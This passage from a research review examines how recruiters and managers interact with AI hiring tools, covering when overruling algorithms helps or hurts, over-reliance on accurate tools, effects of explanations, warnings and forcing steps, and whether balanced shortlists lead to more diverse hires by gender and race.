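Prejudice among managers would explain why they rejected these candidates, but not why diversity was higher when the same kind of manager controlled the whole process. Bursell suggests that managers may have had their own ways of creating diversity, even if these weren't the most meritocratic. For example, a manager might have hired people recommended by existing staff, which would help minority applicants in a shop with many minority workers. Managers couldn't do this if they had to hire from a central list.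 They may also have felt less need to think about fairness once an algorithm had supposedly dealt with it.

The study doesn't establish which of these explanations is right. It also compares hiring as the company changed its methods, without assigning vacancies at random, so other changes at the company could have contributed to the fall in diversity. The study is reasonable evidence that unfair decisions can follow a fair recommendation, but weaker evidence that introducing the algorithm caused the whole decline.

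### Managers who overruled a job test

The Danish recruiters improved on the AI's choices, at least on gender, while the Swedish managers made a balanced list less balanced. Employers therefore need a way to tell whether overruling the AI improves or worsens hiring decisions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, developed one using records from 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work.

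The firms introduced an online test of skills, personality and fit for the job. An algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red rating. Managers could see the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer, so the ratings contained useful information. Longer stays mattered to the firms because they spent weeks training people, and half of the workers who left did so within about 99 days.

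Managers may overrule a test because they know something it doesn't, such as how well an applicant did in an interview. They may also be biased or mistaken. Hoffman and colleagues describe the choice with a simple model:

manager's payoff = (1 − *k*) × worker's value to the firm + *k* × manager's own preference

An unbiased manager has a *k* of 0. The second term covers both favouritism toward a group and honest mistakes, such as managers' overconfidence in their ability to judge people. Well-informed managers and biased managers will both overrule the test often, but only the well-informed ones should end up with better workers.

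To compare managers, the researchers counted how often each one passed over a higher-rated applicant for a lower-rated one, then divided by the largest number possible. Suppose a manager has two jobs to fill and the applicants are three greens and two yellows. If she hires one green and one yellow, she has chosen the yellow over two greens, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so her exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average exception rate in the data was 22%.

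Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher, or roughly 10 percentage points, was associated with 6% to 7% shorter stays, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average.

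The researchers also looked at applicants whom managers passed over at first but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds. The difference between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4%, which could easily be chance. Managers also didn't seem to be giving up longer service to get faster workers, because the people hired by managers who made more exceptions weren't noticeably more productive.

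The data record who was hired but not who received an offer, so if every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow applicant would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. Declined offers are less likely to explain the results, however, because the results were similar when the researchers used only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs.

Hoffman and colleagues didn't measure race, so their results don't show whether managers favoured applicants of a particular race. An employer could use the same method to find out. If managers often passed over Black applicants with green ratings, and those hired later stayed in the job longer than the people chosen ahead of them, that would be strong evidence that the managers' exceptions were biased. Banning exceptions wouldn't necessarily be fair, since any racial gap in the ratings would carry over into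 hiring.

### Better AI, less effort

Human oversight can correct a tool's mistakes only if people look for them. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* raises the concern that better AI gives them less reason to. The paper's model assumes that a recruiter checks a résumé only when the AI leaves enough doubt to justify the effort, so a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. Suppose checking always gives the right answer, but the recruiter would accept up to a 20% chance of being wrong to avoid it. With an AI that is 75% accurate, the recruiter checks and makes no mistakes. With one that is 85% accurate, the recruiter accepts its advice without checking and is wrong 15% of the time.

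Dell'Acqua ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters from an online freelancing platform. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job, the first 12 for practice, and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The résumés described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so each decision had a correct answer. Recruiters worked either without AI or with a tool that was about 75%, 85% or more than 99% accurate, and they knew how accurate their tool was. They could earn a bonus for accurate decisions.

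| AI tool | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% accurate | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds |
| More than 99% accurate | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% tool, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Recruiters with the better tool weren't noticeably less careful than those with no AI, so the difference is better explained by the worse tool making recruiters work harder.

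The evidence that the worse tool led to better decisions is weak. The difference in accuracy was about one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). Recruiters using the worse tool also scored higher on a second measure, which gave them more credit for being confident when they were right, but that result was borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05).

Overruling the AI can also reduce accuracy. Recruiters with the 85% accurate tool were right only 74% of the time, about 11 points worse than if they had accepted every recommendation. For every 100 résumés, they must have overruled about 11 more correct recommendations than incorrect ones. With the 75% accurate tool, they overruled about as many correct recommendations as incorrect ones. The model predicts that overruling improves accuracy because it assumes that checking always works, but recruiters working alone were wrong more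 than a quarter of the time.

Dell'Acqua measured recruiters' effort and accuracy, not how they treated candidates of different races, but the result on effort still suggests a risk. If a tool is right about most applicants but underrates Black applicants, recruiters could trust it enough to stop looking closely, and its errors would then fall mainly on Black applicants. Recruiters might catch more of those errors with a less accurate tool, but deliberately giving them one would be a poor way to protect applicants.

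### When discretion removes bias and when it adds it

Recruiters are most likely to reduce a tool's bias when their own choices are less biased than the tool's. On the Danish portal, the ratio was 0.81 for recruiters working alone, 0.70 for the AI's top picks, and 0.79 for the people whom recruiters chose from the AI's list. This is roughly what one would expect if recruiters mixed their own judgement with the AI's.

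The Swedish result doesn't fit this pattern. The list was proportionate, yet managers produced a less diverse workforce with it than they had on their own. A balanced shortlist therefore doesn't guarantee balanced hiring, and an employer can't test the tool and the recruiters separately and assume that the combined result will fall somewhere in between. The employer has to compare who applied, who was on the list and who got an interview.

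The information recruiters see probably matters too. The Danish search results hid names, while the Swedish managers received a list of them. LSE's *Big data from online recruitment platforms show discrimination* reports that recruiters on another online platform treated otherwise identical jobseekers in the same search results differently according to their ethnic background. According to Kaya and Bogers, people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4% to 19% fewer contacts on that platform. Hiding names might have prevented some of this, but the Danish and Swedish studies differ in too many other ways to show that it would have changed the Swedish result.

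The stage of hiring may also help explain the difference. Danish recruiters contacted about 23 people per vacancy, so they could include one more woman without giving up a strong male candidate. A manager choosing a few people to interview has to leave out more of the qualified applicants, so personal preferences can affect the outcome more.

Hoffman and colleagues studied simple jobs in which people worked alone, and they caution that a manager's knowledge may be more useful in complex jobs. Limiting managers' freedom to overrule a test could therefore make sense for a call centre but lead to worse choices for a senior engineering post. Neither their study nor Dell'Acqua's shows whether such limits would help or hurt Black applicants in either job.

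## Does the way a recommendation is shown change who is chosen?

It can, but most of the direct evidence is about gender, not race. In one experiment, people saw the same AI recommendations with different words highlighted, and the gender gap in one kind of error fell by half. Other changes had less effect. For example, a warning that the tool makes mistakes led people to check more, but they didn't choose better applicants.

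Some designs make people less likely to follow both good and bad advice. Suppose a tool is right about 90 applicants and wrongly rejects 10 Black applicants. If a recruiter followed 40% of its advice instead of 80%, four fewer of those 10 would be wrongly rejected, as long as the recruiter judged them correctly. But the recruiter would also ignore the tool's correct advice on 36 more applicants. A better design would reduce reliance only when the advice is biased. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if it includes both good and bad advice and measures how often people follow each.

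### Labels, scores, tiers and ranks

The way a tool displays its output affects how visible a small bias is. Suppose a tool scores two equally qualified applicants 80.1 and 79.8 because it marks the second down by 0.3 points, the average penalty An and colleagues found for Black men. A recruiter who sees the scores will probably treat the two as equal. If the tool shows only a yes or no with a cut-off of 80, the first applicant gets a yes and the second a no. A ranking puts the first above the second without showing how close they are. Colour tiers hide the difference unless a boundary falls between the two scores.

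None of the experiments discussed here shows the same biased advice in all three formats, as a label, a score and a rank. The closest is *Check the box!* (2023), in which 93 people, mostly students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. Some saw one overall matching score for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one whose academic title it didn't recognise.

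Whether people saw a single score or three ratings made no detectable difference to whom they chose. For the first job, people with the single score picked 4.17 of the five best applicants on average, and people with three ratings picked 4.28. Both groups could open the details and did so about equally often. The task may also have been too easy to reveal a difference, since everyone had up to ten minutes to compare only ten applicants. With hundreds of applicants, fewer recruiters would open the details.

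Rankings may be harder to resist. In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) found that people choosing from AI-ranked applicants tended to leave the ranking as it was, a status quo bias. Those who looked up more information chose better applicants.

Reliance also depends on the advice itself. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, kept the display the same and changed only the model behind it. US online workers read eight short biographies and picked the four people who belonged to a given occupation, such as surgeons from a mix of surgeons and physicians. Each set had equal numbers of men and women. Some participants worked alone, while others saw yes-or-no recommendations from a neural network, a simpler model based on which words appeared, or a random process.

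| Advice in the surgeon task | Surgeons correctly picked | Women's rate minus men's | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | −6 points | – |
| Random | 61% | −13 points | 56% |
| Neural network | 68% | −3 points | 65% |
| Word-based model | 74% | −16 points | 81% |

The word-based model helped people most but left a large gap against female surgeons. Averaged over all six occupations, people followed 76% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 62% of the neural network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the simpler model's choices easier to understand. Another possibility is that people would have made the same mistakes without it.

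The evidence on bias is weaker. Peng and colleagues argue that the neural network reduced human bias while the word-based model increased it. But random advice, which was not significantly more accurate for men than for women, also produced a significant gap against female surgeons. Some of the differences in the gender gap may therefore be noise.

Yes-or-no labels changed people's choices even when the labels were random and contained no information. People working alone were wrong about 43% of the time, so people shown wrong random labels would have agreed with about 43% of them if they had ignored the labels. They agreed with 62%, which implies a reliance weight of about 0.3.

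### Before or after the recruiter's own judgement

Asking recruiters for their own decision first should weaken anchoring, because they then have to change their minds to follow the advice.

Deciding before seeing an AI's advice doesn't eliminate reliance on it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people made a hiring decision, saw a language model's advice and then decided again. When people had the same information as the AI, 88.7% of their final decisions matched its advice, even without an explanation. Much of that agreement may have existed before they saw the advice. Because everyone decided first, the experiment doesn't show how much higher the figure would have been if the advice had come at the start.

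Langer, König and Busch (2020) compared versions of automated support for personnel selection in a laboratory experiment with 122 people. According to the summary in *Check the box!*, people who received a ranking before reading about the candidates were less satisfied with their decisions and felt less capable than those who read first. This is a reason to show the ranking later, but it isn't evidence that the timing changed who was chosen.

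Recording recruiters' first decisions, before they see the AI's advice, would also help an employer measure racial effects. If recruiters select 30 Black and 70 White applicants before seeing the advice, and 24 Black and 76 White applicants afterwards, the advice has probably shifted six places from Black to White applicants. Most employers have no such record. Recruiters would have to read every application before getting any help, which is feasible for 20 finalists. With 400 applications, it would remove most of the time saved.

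### Do explanations help people catch bias?

An explanation could reveal that a recommendation is based on something irrelevant, such as a name or a club membership, but it could also make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested both possibilities with gender. They asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. The AI labelled eight correctly but, in line with gender stereotypes, mislabelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

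Everyone saw the same recommendations. One group got no explanation, a second saw words relevant to the job highlighted, such as "research", and a third saw words associated with gender highlighted, such as "husband" or "she". The highlighting came from two real models that used different vocabularies but gave the same recommendation for all 14 biographies.

Neither kind of explanation made participants more accurate. They were right 59% of the time without explanations, 57% with job-related words highlighted and 58% with gendered words highlighted. But the explanations changed which people they were wrong about. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of female professors and 22% of male professors for teachers, a gap of 19.3 percentage points. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting job-related words widened it.

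People who saw gendered words became more willing to overrule the AI when it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one, so the narrower gap didn't come from better detection of errors. They also mistook more male professors for teachers, so part of the narrowing came from treating men worse. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University of Texas summary of the study, reports that people overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often with gendered explanations than with job-related ones.

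People overruled 52% of recommendations when they rated the AI's procedures least fair and 31% when they rated them most fair. The extra overruling applied about equally to correct and incorrect recommendations. This is a problem for employers because a vendor can choose what the explanations highlight. If a tool marks down Black applicants but its explanations mention only degrees and skills, recruiters may consider it fair and follow it more closely. The experiment didn't test race, though, and highlighting a Black Student Union membership might not provoke the same suspicion as highlighting "she".

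Modern language models can also show written reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested whether showing this reasoning helps people use information the AI lacks. Participants saw ratings of candidates' education and experience, and in the second half of the task they also saw a rating of personality fit. They knew the AI didn't have the personality rating, which had the largest effect on the correct answer.

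When people had a personality rating that the AI lacked, they overruled the AI more often, as they should have, but the increase was smaller if they saw the AI's reasoning. With the rating, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with a short version and 81.7% with a long one. The rating raised their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning and by 15.0 with the long version. Reading the AI's reasons made people give less weight to what they alone knew. A recruiter might similarly neglect something learned in conversation, such as the reason for a gap in an applicant's employment.

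This experiment used invented candidates and ordinary online participants. There is less evidence on how professionals react. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) compared a plain dashboard with three styles of explanation among 410 HR managers in Germany. Managers' knowledge of AI affected how helpful and trustworthy they found the explanations, but finding an explanation helpful or trustworthy doesn't necessarily mean making better choices.

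Research outside hiring has found similar results. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews earlier experiments and finds that explanations often failed to help people tell good AI advice from bad, and sometimes made them worse at it. In some studies people made better decisions with explanations, but this may be because they followed an accurate AI more often, which would not help when the recommendation is biased.

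### Steps that force people to think

An explanation is useful only if people read it critically. Designers can encourage this with cognitive forcing, an added step that interrupts a quick, automatic decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps outside hiring. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so the meal would have fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time.

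In the ordinary designs, people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Each of the three forcing designs added a step: people had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly.

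The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The column for correct advice is calculated from the other two, so it is approximate.

| Design | AI wrong | AI right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Advice with a forcing step | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Forcing steps helped much more when the AI's advice was wrong than they hurt when it was right, so the reduction in reliance was partly selective. But the advice was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. When the advice was wrong, people with a forcing step still did much worse than people with no AI.

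This trade-off might still be worthwhile in hiring. If most of a tool's errors affected Black applicants, fewer errors on those applicants could narrow a racial gap even if overall accuracy stayed the same. That would depend on how easily people could notice the errors. Someone who thinks for 30 seconds may realise that rice has more carbohydrates than chicken, but may not realise, even after careful thought, that a résumé deserved 82 points instead of 79.

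The better a design protected people from wrong advice, the less they liked it, and recruiters who dislike a step may click through it. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, only people who enjoy demanding thought performed significantly better with forcing when the advice was wrong. If recruiters differ in the same way, an applicant's protection would depend partly on which recruiter reviewed the application.

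### Hiding names and photos

Hiding names and photos stops recruiters from reacting to the most obvious signs of race. In the experiment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, hiding names removed a gender gap in human scores. But if the names are hidden from the recruiter and not from the AI tool, the recruiter may be less likely to notice if the tool gives low scores mostly to Black applicants.

Hiding applicants' identity may not matter much where people correct scores without noticing a pattern, as the German-speaking participants did for Turkish applicants. They could have compared scores with qualifications even without names. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* also found that recruiters on the Danish job portal moved the AI's choices toward gender parity even though the search results hid names. But if sympathy for an underrated group or suspicion of the tool drives the correction, hiding identity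 would weaken it.

Removing names leaves other clues to gender and race. Peng and colleagues removed names from the biographies in their study but left pronouns. Participants without AI correctly picked female paralegals 9 percentage points more often than male ones, and female teachers 10 points more often. A college, an address or a volunteer role can reveal race much as a name can.

Hiding these details would be most effective if the employer hid them from both the tool and the recruiter. Even then, outcomes may not be equal, because the tool may still reward qualifications that one group has more often. In the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, the explanations that left out gender were the ones that widened the gap.

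A clear test would compare how often recruiters choose Black and White applicants when they see the same biased recommendations with and without names. None of the experiments covered here makes this comparison.

### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

A warning is easy to add and could prompt people to look for errors. *Check the box!* tested two kinds. One group was told that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. Another was told that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. A third group received only basic instructions.

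The error warning led people to check more. For the first job, they opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the basic group. But they didn't choose significantly better applicants. On average, they picked 4.39 of the five best applicants for the first job, compared with 4.10 in the basic group, and 4.39 for the second job, compared with 4.46. They rated their own decisions higher, though, so a warning could make recruiters more confident without making them more accurate.

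The reminder of responsibility had no detectable effect on checking or on choices. Malin and colleagues also found that neither stressing responsibility nor explaining the AI's possible shortcomings changed how strongly searching for information was linked to better choices. These results suggest that a notice that merely tells recruiters they are accountable may do little.

Neither of two results suggests that a general reminder about bias helps people recognize which recommendations to reject, though a warning might help by telling them what kind of error to expect. Professionals who saw the Joint Research Centre's warning about discrimination followed the biased AI no less than others followed the fair one. The US experiment didn't show that taking an implicit association test helped people resist biased advice.

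Practice with real errors may be more effective. *Check the box!* cites experiments outside hiring in which people who saw a system fail during training relied on it less later. It suggests adding errors to hiring tools and pointing them out when recruiters miss them. An employer could plant pairs of fictitious applications that have equal qualifications but differ by race and have racially biased scores. This would teach recruiters what the bias looks like and show the employer how often they catch it.

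### Time pressure

Recruiters in a hurry may check recommendations less and make more prejudiced decisions. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether rushing increases prejudice, using film choices rather than hiring. Participants chose films recommended by strangers, and the researchers randomly gave the strangers names that suggested either the participant's own group or a different one. Participants favoured recommendations from their own group when they had to rush, but the names made no detectable difference when they had more time.

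The researchers describe this with a simple model:

probability of choosing an option = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*(1 − *b*)))

Here *u* is how much the person would value the option, and *b* is the bias against the other group, which is zero for the person's own group. The bias is larger when people are rushed. With *u* = 1, a person chooses an option from their own group 73% of the time. If *b* is 0.1 in a slow decision, they choose an equally good option from the other group 71% of the time. If *b* rises to 0.5 in a rushed decision, the figure drops to 62%. (The values of *u* and *b* are invented for illustration.)

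An algorithm that learns from rushed choices can pass the bias on to people who aren't in a hurry. Agan and colleagues trained one recommendation algorithm on rushed choices and another on unhurried ones, and the first was more biased. They found a similar pattern on Facebook. The News Feed, which learns largely from quick scrolling, ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race, even after the researchers accounted for how much users wanted to see each post. They detected no bias in the tool that suggests new friends, a choice people make more carefully. The two Facebook algorithms also differ in other ways, so the laboratory result is better evidence that speed was the cause.

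Ranking can also make a small bias more consistent. Suppose recruiters click on 50% of White applicants and 49% of equally qualified Black applicants. An algorithm that ranks applicants by their predicted chance of a click could put every White applicant above every equally qualified Black applicant, even though the difference hardly matters in any single choice. Hiring tools that learn from which résumés recruiters open could have this problem. Learning from slower decisions, such as ratings after an interview, might reduce it, though those can also be biased.

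Time pressure could still help Black applicants in some cases, because a rushed recruiter may follow a fair tool instead of acting on a prejudice. No experiment here varies how much time recruiters with AI advice have. In the second field experiment by Aka and colleagues, recruiters faced thousands of applicants and couldn't read every file closely. Those with AI interview reports could save time by looking only at people who had completed the interview and passed its threshold. This would turn a report meant to add information into a filter, and applicants who skipped the interview might get no attention.

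### Recommending only where people need help

A tool doesn't have to give advice about every applicant. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, let the algorithm recommend hiring, recommend not hiring or make no recommendation. They split the result of an assisted decision into two parts:

expected result = result if everyone followed the algorithm + gain or loss when people depart from it

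Most developers try to improve only the first part. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that a tool should also account for when people follow advice and where they already decide well. Suppose a recruiter decides correctly on 90% of the 50 applicants she has met and 60% of the 50 she knows only from résumés, while an algorithm is correct for 75% of each group. If she always follows the algorithm, she gets 75 of 100 decisions right, the same number as she would alone. If it gives advice only about the 50 she hasn't met, and she follows it, she gets about 83 right.

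McLaughlin and Spiess tested this idea in an online experiment in which each person made 25 simulated hiring decisions and different participants were given different recommendation algorithms. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that advice changes people's minds only when they are unsure. People who used it made better decisions than people without advice and than the best algorithm on its own. In a review they cite, people working with an algorithm did better than either alone in only 16 of 53 articles.

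This design targets reliance more precisely than a warning or a delay, because it aims to give good advice where people need it and withhold advice that would replace a better human judgement. But the experiment measured the quality of decisions, so the design's effect on racial gaps is unknown. If recruiters undervalue strong Black applicants, an algorithm trained to find people's mistakes might learn to recommend those applicants, but only if its data show how good they were. If the data record only whom recruiters approved, the algorithm can't distinguish the strong applicants they rejected from the weak ones.

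## Do balanced shortlists lead to more diverse hires?

Balanced shortlists usually lead to more diverse hires, but diversity tends to increase less among hires than on the shortlist. In simulations based on nearly 800,000 applications to technology companies, giving women half the places on each shortlist raised their share of finalists from 31% to 41%. A balanced shortlist helps least when the algorithm selects for the same qualities as the hiring manager, even if neither is biased. Most of this evidence is about gender, because researchers have rarely tested balanced shortlists by race.

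### How a ranking can guarantee each group a share

LinkedIn uses such a ranking in Recruiter, a product that lets employers search its members' profiles. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, explain how it works. A model first scores every candidate who matches the search. The software then fills the list from the top, keeping each gender within limits in the first *k* places:

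minimum = *k* × target share, rounded down

maximum = *k* × target share, rounded up

If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the software takes that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it takes the highest scorer from any gender still below its maximum.

Suppose the target for women is 40% and the five highest scores all belong to men. Men take the first two places. The minimum for women in the first three places is one (3 × 0.4 = 1.2, rounded down), so the highest-scoring woman comes third. Another man comes fourth, and the woman with the next-highest score comes fifth.

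LinkedIn aims to match women's share of the top results to their share of the members who fit the search. If 20% of matching engineers are women, about 20% of the top results will be women. A balanced shortlist instead gives women half the places, whatever their share of the pool.

In 2018, LinkedIn tested the ranking for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of users, half of whom saw the new version. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number of positive replies didn't change significantly, and LinkedIn extended the ranking to all users. But Geyik and colleagues don't report how many messages went to women or whom employers hired, so the test doesn't show whether more women got jobs.

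### Why a balanced list can leave the hire unchanged

Suppose 20 women and 80 men of equal average quality apply for one job. The algorithm's top ten would include about two women, but the employer requires a shortlist of five women and five men.

If the manager and the algorithm rank candidates identically, the rule doesn't change who is hired. The manager hires the algorithm's top candidate, who would be on either list and is a woman 20% of the time. Even an employer with five vacancies would hire the same people, since anyone in the overall top five is also in the top five of their own gender.

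If the manager's criteria are unrelated to the algorithm's, all ten people on the list have the same chance of being hired, so the hire is a woman 50% of the time.

The difference arises because the shortlist contains the top 25% of the women but only the top 6% of the men. The shortlisted women therefore have lower scores on average, although the women and men in the pool are equally good. This hurts the women's chances only if the manager values the same qualities that the algorithm scores.

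Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, develop this idea into a general model. Every applicant has one score from the algorithm and one from the manager, and both scores follow the same normal distribution for men and women. The algorithm sets a lower cut-off for women so that equal numbers pass, while the manager uses one cut-off for everyone. The correlation between the two scores, θ, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Among shortlisted candidates, the model implies:

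gender gap in the manager's scores = θ × gender gap in the algorithm's scores

In the example, the algorithm would score the shortlisted men about 0.7 standard deviations above the shortlisted women on average. If θ were 0.43, the gap in the manager's scores would be 0.3, and the job would go to a woman a little over a third of the time.

The model also suggests that employers gain when the algorithm and the manager disagree. If each remains equally good at judging applicants, the average quality of hires is highest when θ is 0, because a manager who repeats the algorithm's assessment adds no information.

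### Simulated shortlists at eight companies

Parasurama and Ipeirotis then used records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. A typical job attracted 233 applicants, of whom 36 passed screening and about 7 got past the first interview. The records contained decisions but no scores, so the researchers trained one model to predict screeners' decisions from résumés and another to predict managers' decisions. They used the correlation between these predictions to simulate a balanced shortlist for jobs where women were a minority of applicants.

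| Job category | Correlation (θ) | Women among applicants | Women among finalists, with a balanced shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 45% |
| Legal and PR | 0.35 | 35% | 44% |
| Customer service and account management | 0.44 | 38% | 47% |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 41% |

Finalists here are people who got past the first interview. Overall, the balanced shortlist raised women's share by 19 percentage points, and the managers' choices then reduced it by 9. About half the gain remained, an improvement that still left women well short of parity.

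These results could make an unbiased manager look biased. If half the shortlist and 41% of the finalists are women, a shortlisted woman was about 0.69 times as likely to become a finalist as a shortlisted man. An auditor who looked only at the manager's decisions would see an impact ratio well below 0.8. But an unbiased manager doesn't explain the results at the Swedish food retailer, where minority applicants had done as well on the tests as everyone else.

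Parasurama and Ipeirotis attribute the differences between jobs mainly to the correlation. Across 254 individual jobs, those with a higher correlation tended to have fewer female finalists, but the averages in the table don't follow this pattern. Legal and finance jobs had the same share of female applicants, yet finance had slightly more female finalists despite its higher correlation. Other factors, such as how many people pass each stage, probably matter too.

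The simulation may understate the benefit of balanced shortlists. Both models used only résumés, while real managers also learn from interviews, which should make their judgements less similar to the screeners'. The simulation may also overstate the benefit, because it assumes that managers don't react to the policy. A manager who knows that women faced a lower cut-off might discount all the women on the list.

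### Shortlisting people the manager would rate highly

Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a shortlist that accounts for the manager's likely opinion. It still has equal numbers of men and women with high algorithm scores, but it also minimizes the gender gap in the scores the manager is predicted to give.

Suppose two women are competing for the last place on a shortlist. The algorithm scores them 80 and 78, and the manager would probably score them 60 and 75. An ordinary balanced shortlist would include the first woman, while the proposed one would include the second, who has a much better chance of getting the job.

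Of the seven screening methods the researchers simulated, this one produced the highest share of women among hires. They plot the size of the improvement but don't give a percentage. They also report little loss in the quality of hires, but that evidence is weaker because the records don't include job performance, so the researchers generated the quality scores themselves.

Matching the share of women on the shortlist to their share of the applicant pool, a target similar to LinkedIn's, slightly reduced the share of women hired. Screeners at these companies had passed women at higher rates than men, and the target removed that advantage. If an employer set the same kind of target by race, it could also remove the slight advantage that some recent language models give Black candidates.

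### When the person choosing prefers one group

Parasurama and Ipeirotis's theoretical model assumes an unbiased manager. In *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019), Peng, Nushi and colleagues tested how people choose from lists with different shares of women. For each of 14 professions, 300 online workers read eight short biographies and ranked the four people they would recommend to a friend. The researchers randomly assigned gender to the biographies by changing names and pronouns. A third of the workers saw a list with equal numbers of men and women.

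In ten professions, participants who saw a balanced list showed no significant gender preference. These included plumbing and orthopaedic surgery, where only about 4% and 5% of workers are women. But participants did favour one gender in the other four:

- Obstetrician-gynaecologists: 60% of those chosen were women
- Nannies: 58%
- Urologists: 47%
- Dermatologists: 45%

Making the list a quarter or three-quarters women didn't remove these preferences. The evidence is strong for obstetrician-gynaecologists and nannies, but the results for urologists and dermatologists wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 professions. With only 100 people per list, the experiment could also have missed a bias of three or four percentage points in the other ten professions.

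Peng and colleagues conclude that balanced lists can correct the shortage of women in many fields. However, their experiment is close to a best case, because gender was assigned at random and the women on each list were therefore as well qualified as the men. An employer with few female applicants would have to go further down its ranking to find four women, and a manager whose criteria were similar to the ranking's would then rate those women lower.

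Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested how LinkedIn's re-ranking method affects hiring choices. They showed 1,079 online workers lists of ten people, three of them women, from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help with errands and odd jobs. Participants saw the lists in TaskRabbit's order, which put the women mostly near the bottom, in a random order, or in a re-ranked order that put women second, fourth and sixth. They then chose four people in order of preference. The table shows how often their first choice was a woman.

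| Job | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

Re-ranking brought women's share of first choices close to their 30% share of the list. For moving jobs, about two-thirds of the improvement also appeared with the random order, so removing TaskRabbit's ranking accounted for much of the benefit. The effect was smaller across all four choices, with women's share rising from 23.3% to 28.5% for moving jobs.

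Re-ranking appeared to help most when women had profiles similar to the men's but were low on the list. Women's share of the four choices for moving jobs then rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. When the men had completed many more tasks, it rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%. Moving women up the list can get them noticed, but it can't make up for a weaker record or fully overcome a belief that men are better at moving furniture.

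### Shortlists and hires at real companies

A field experiment at a global telecommunications and engineering company shows that more diverse shortlists don't always lead to more diverse hiring. Managers who watched a five-minute diversity training video shortly before reviewing CVs became 12% more likely to shortlist women and 13% more likely to shortlist people of other nationalities, according to Raconteur's *How behaviourally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*. But *Behaviorally Designed Training Leads to More Diverse Hiring* (Arslan, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports an increase in hiring only for people of other nationalities, whom managers were 20% more likely to hire.

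*Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2023) describes how managers' choices undermined Facebook's effort to find more diverse candidates. From 2016, recruiters earned one point for each hire and a bonus point if the person added to the company's diversity. The managers who made the final decisions had no such incentive and turned down many of these candidates. Many recruiters then went back to their usual methods.

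It may help if the person who screens candidates is not the person who decides whom to hire. Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2025) describes a technology company that moved shortlisting from line managers to its HR department and then hired more women, although it hadn't set out to. The article's explanation is partly that line managers were short of time and relied on colleagues' recommendations and assumptions about who would fit.

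### How far the results apply to race

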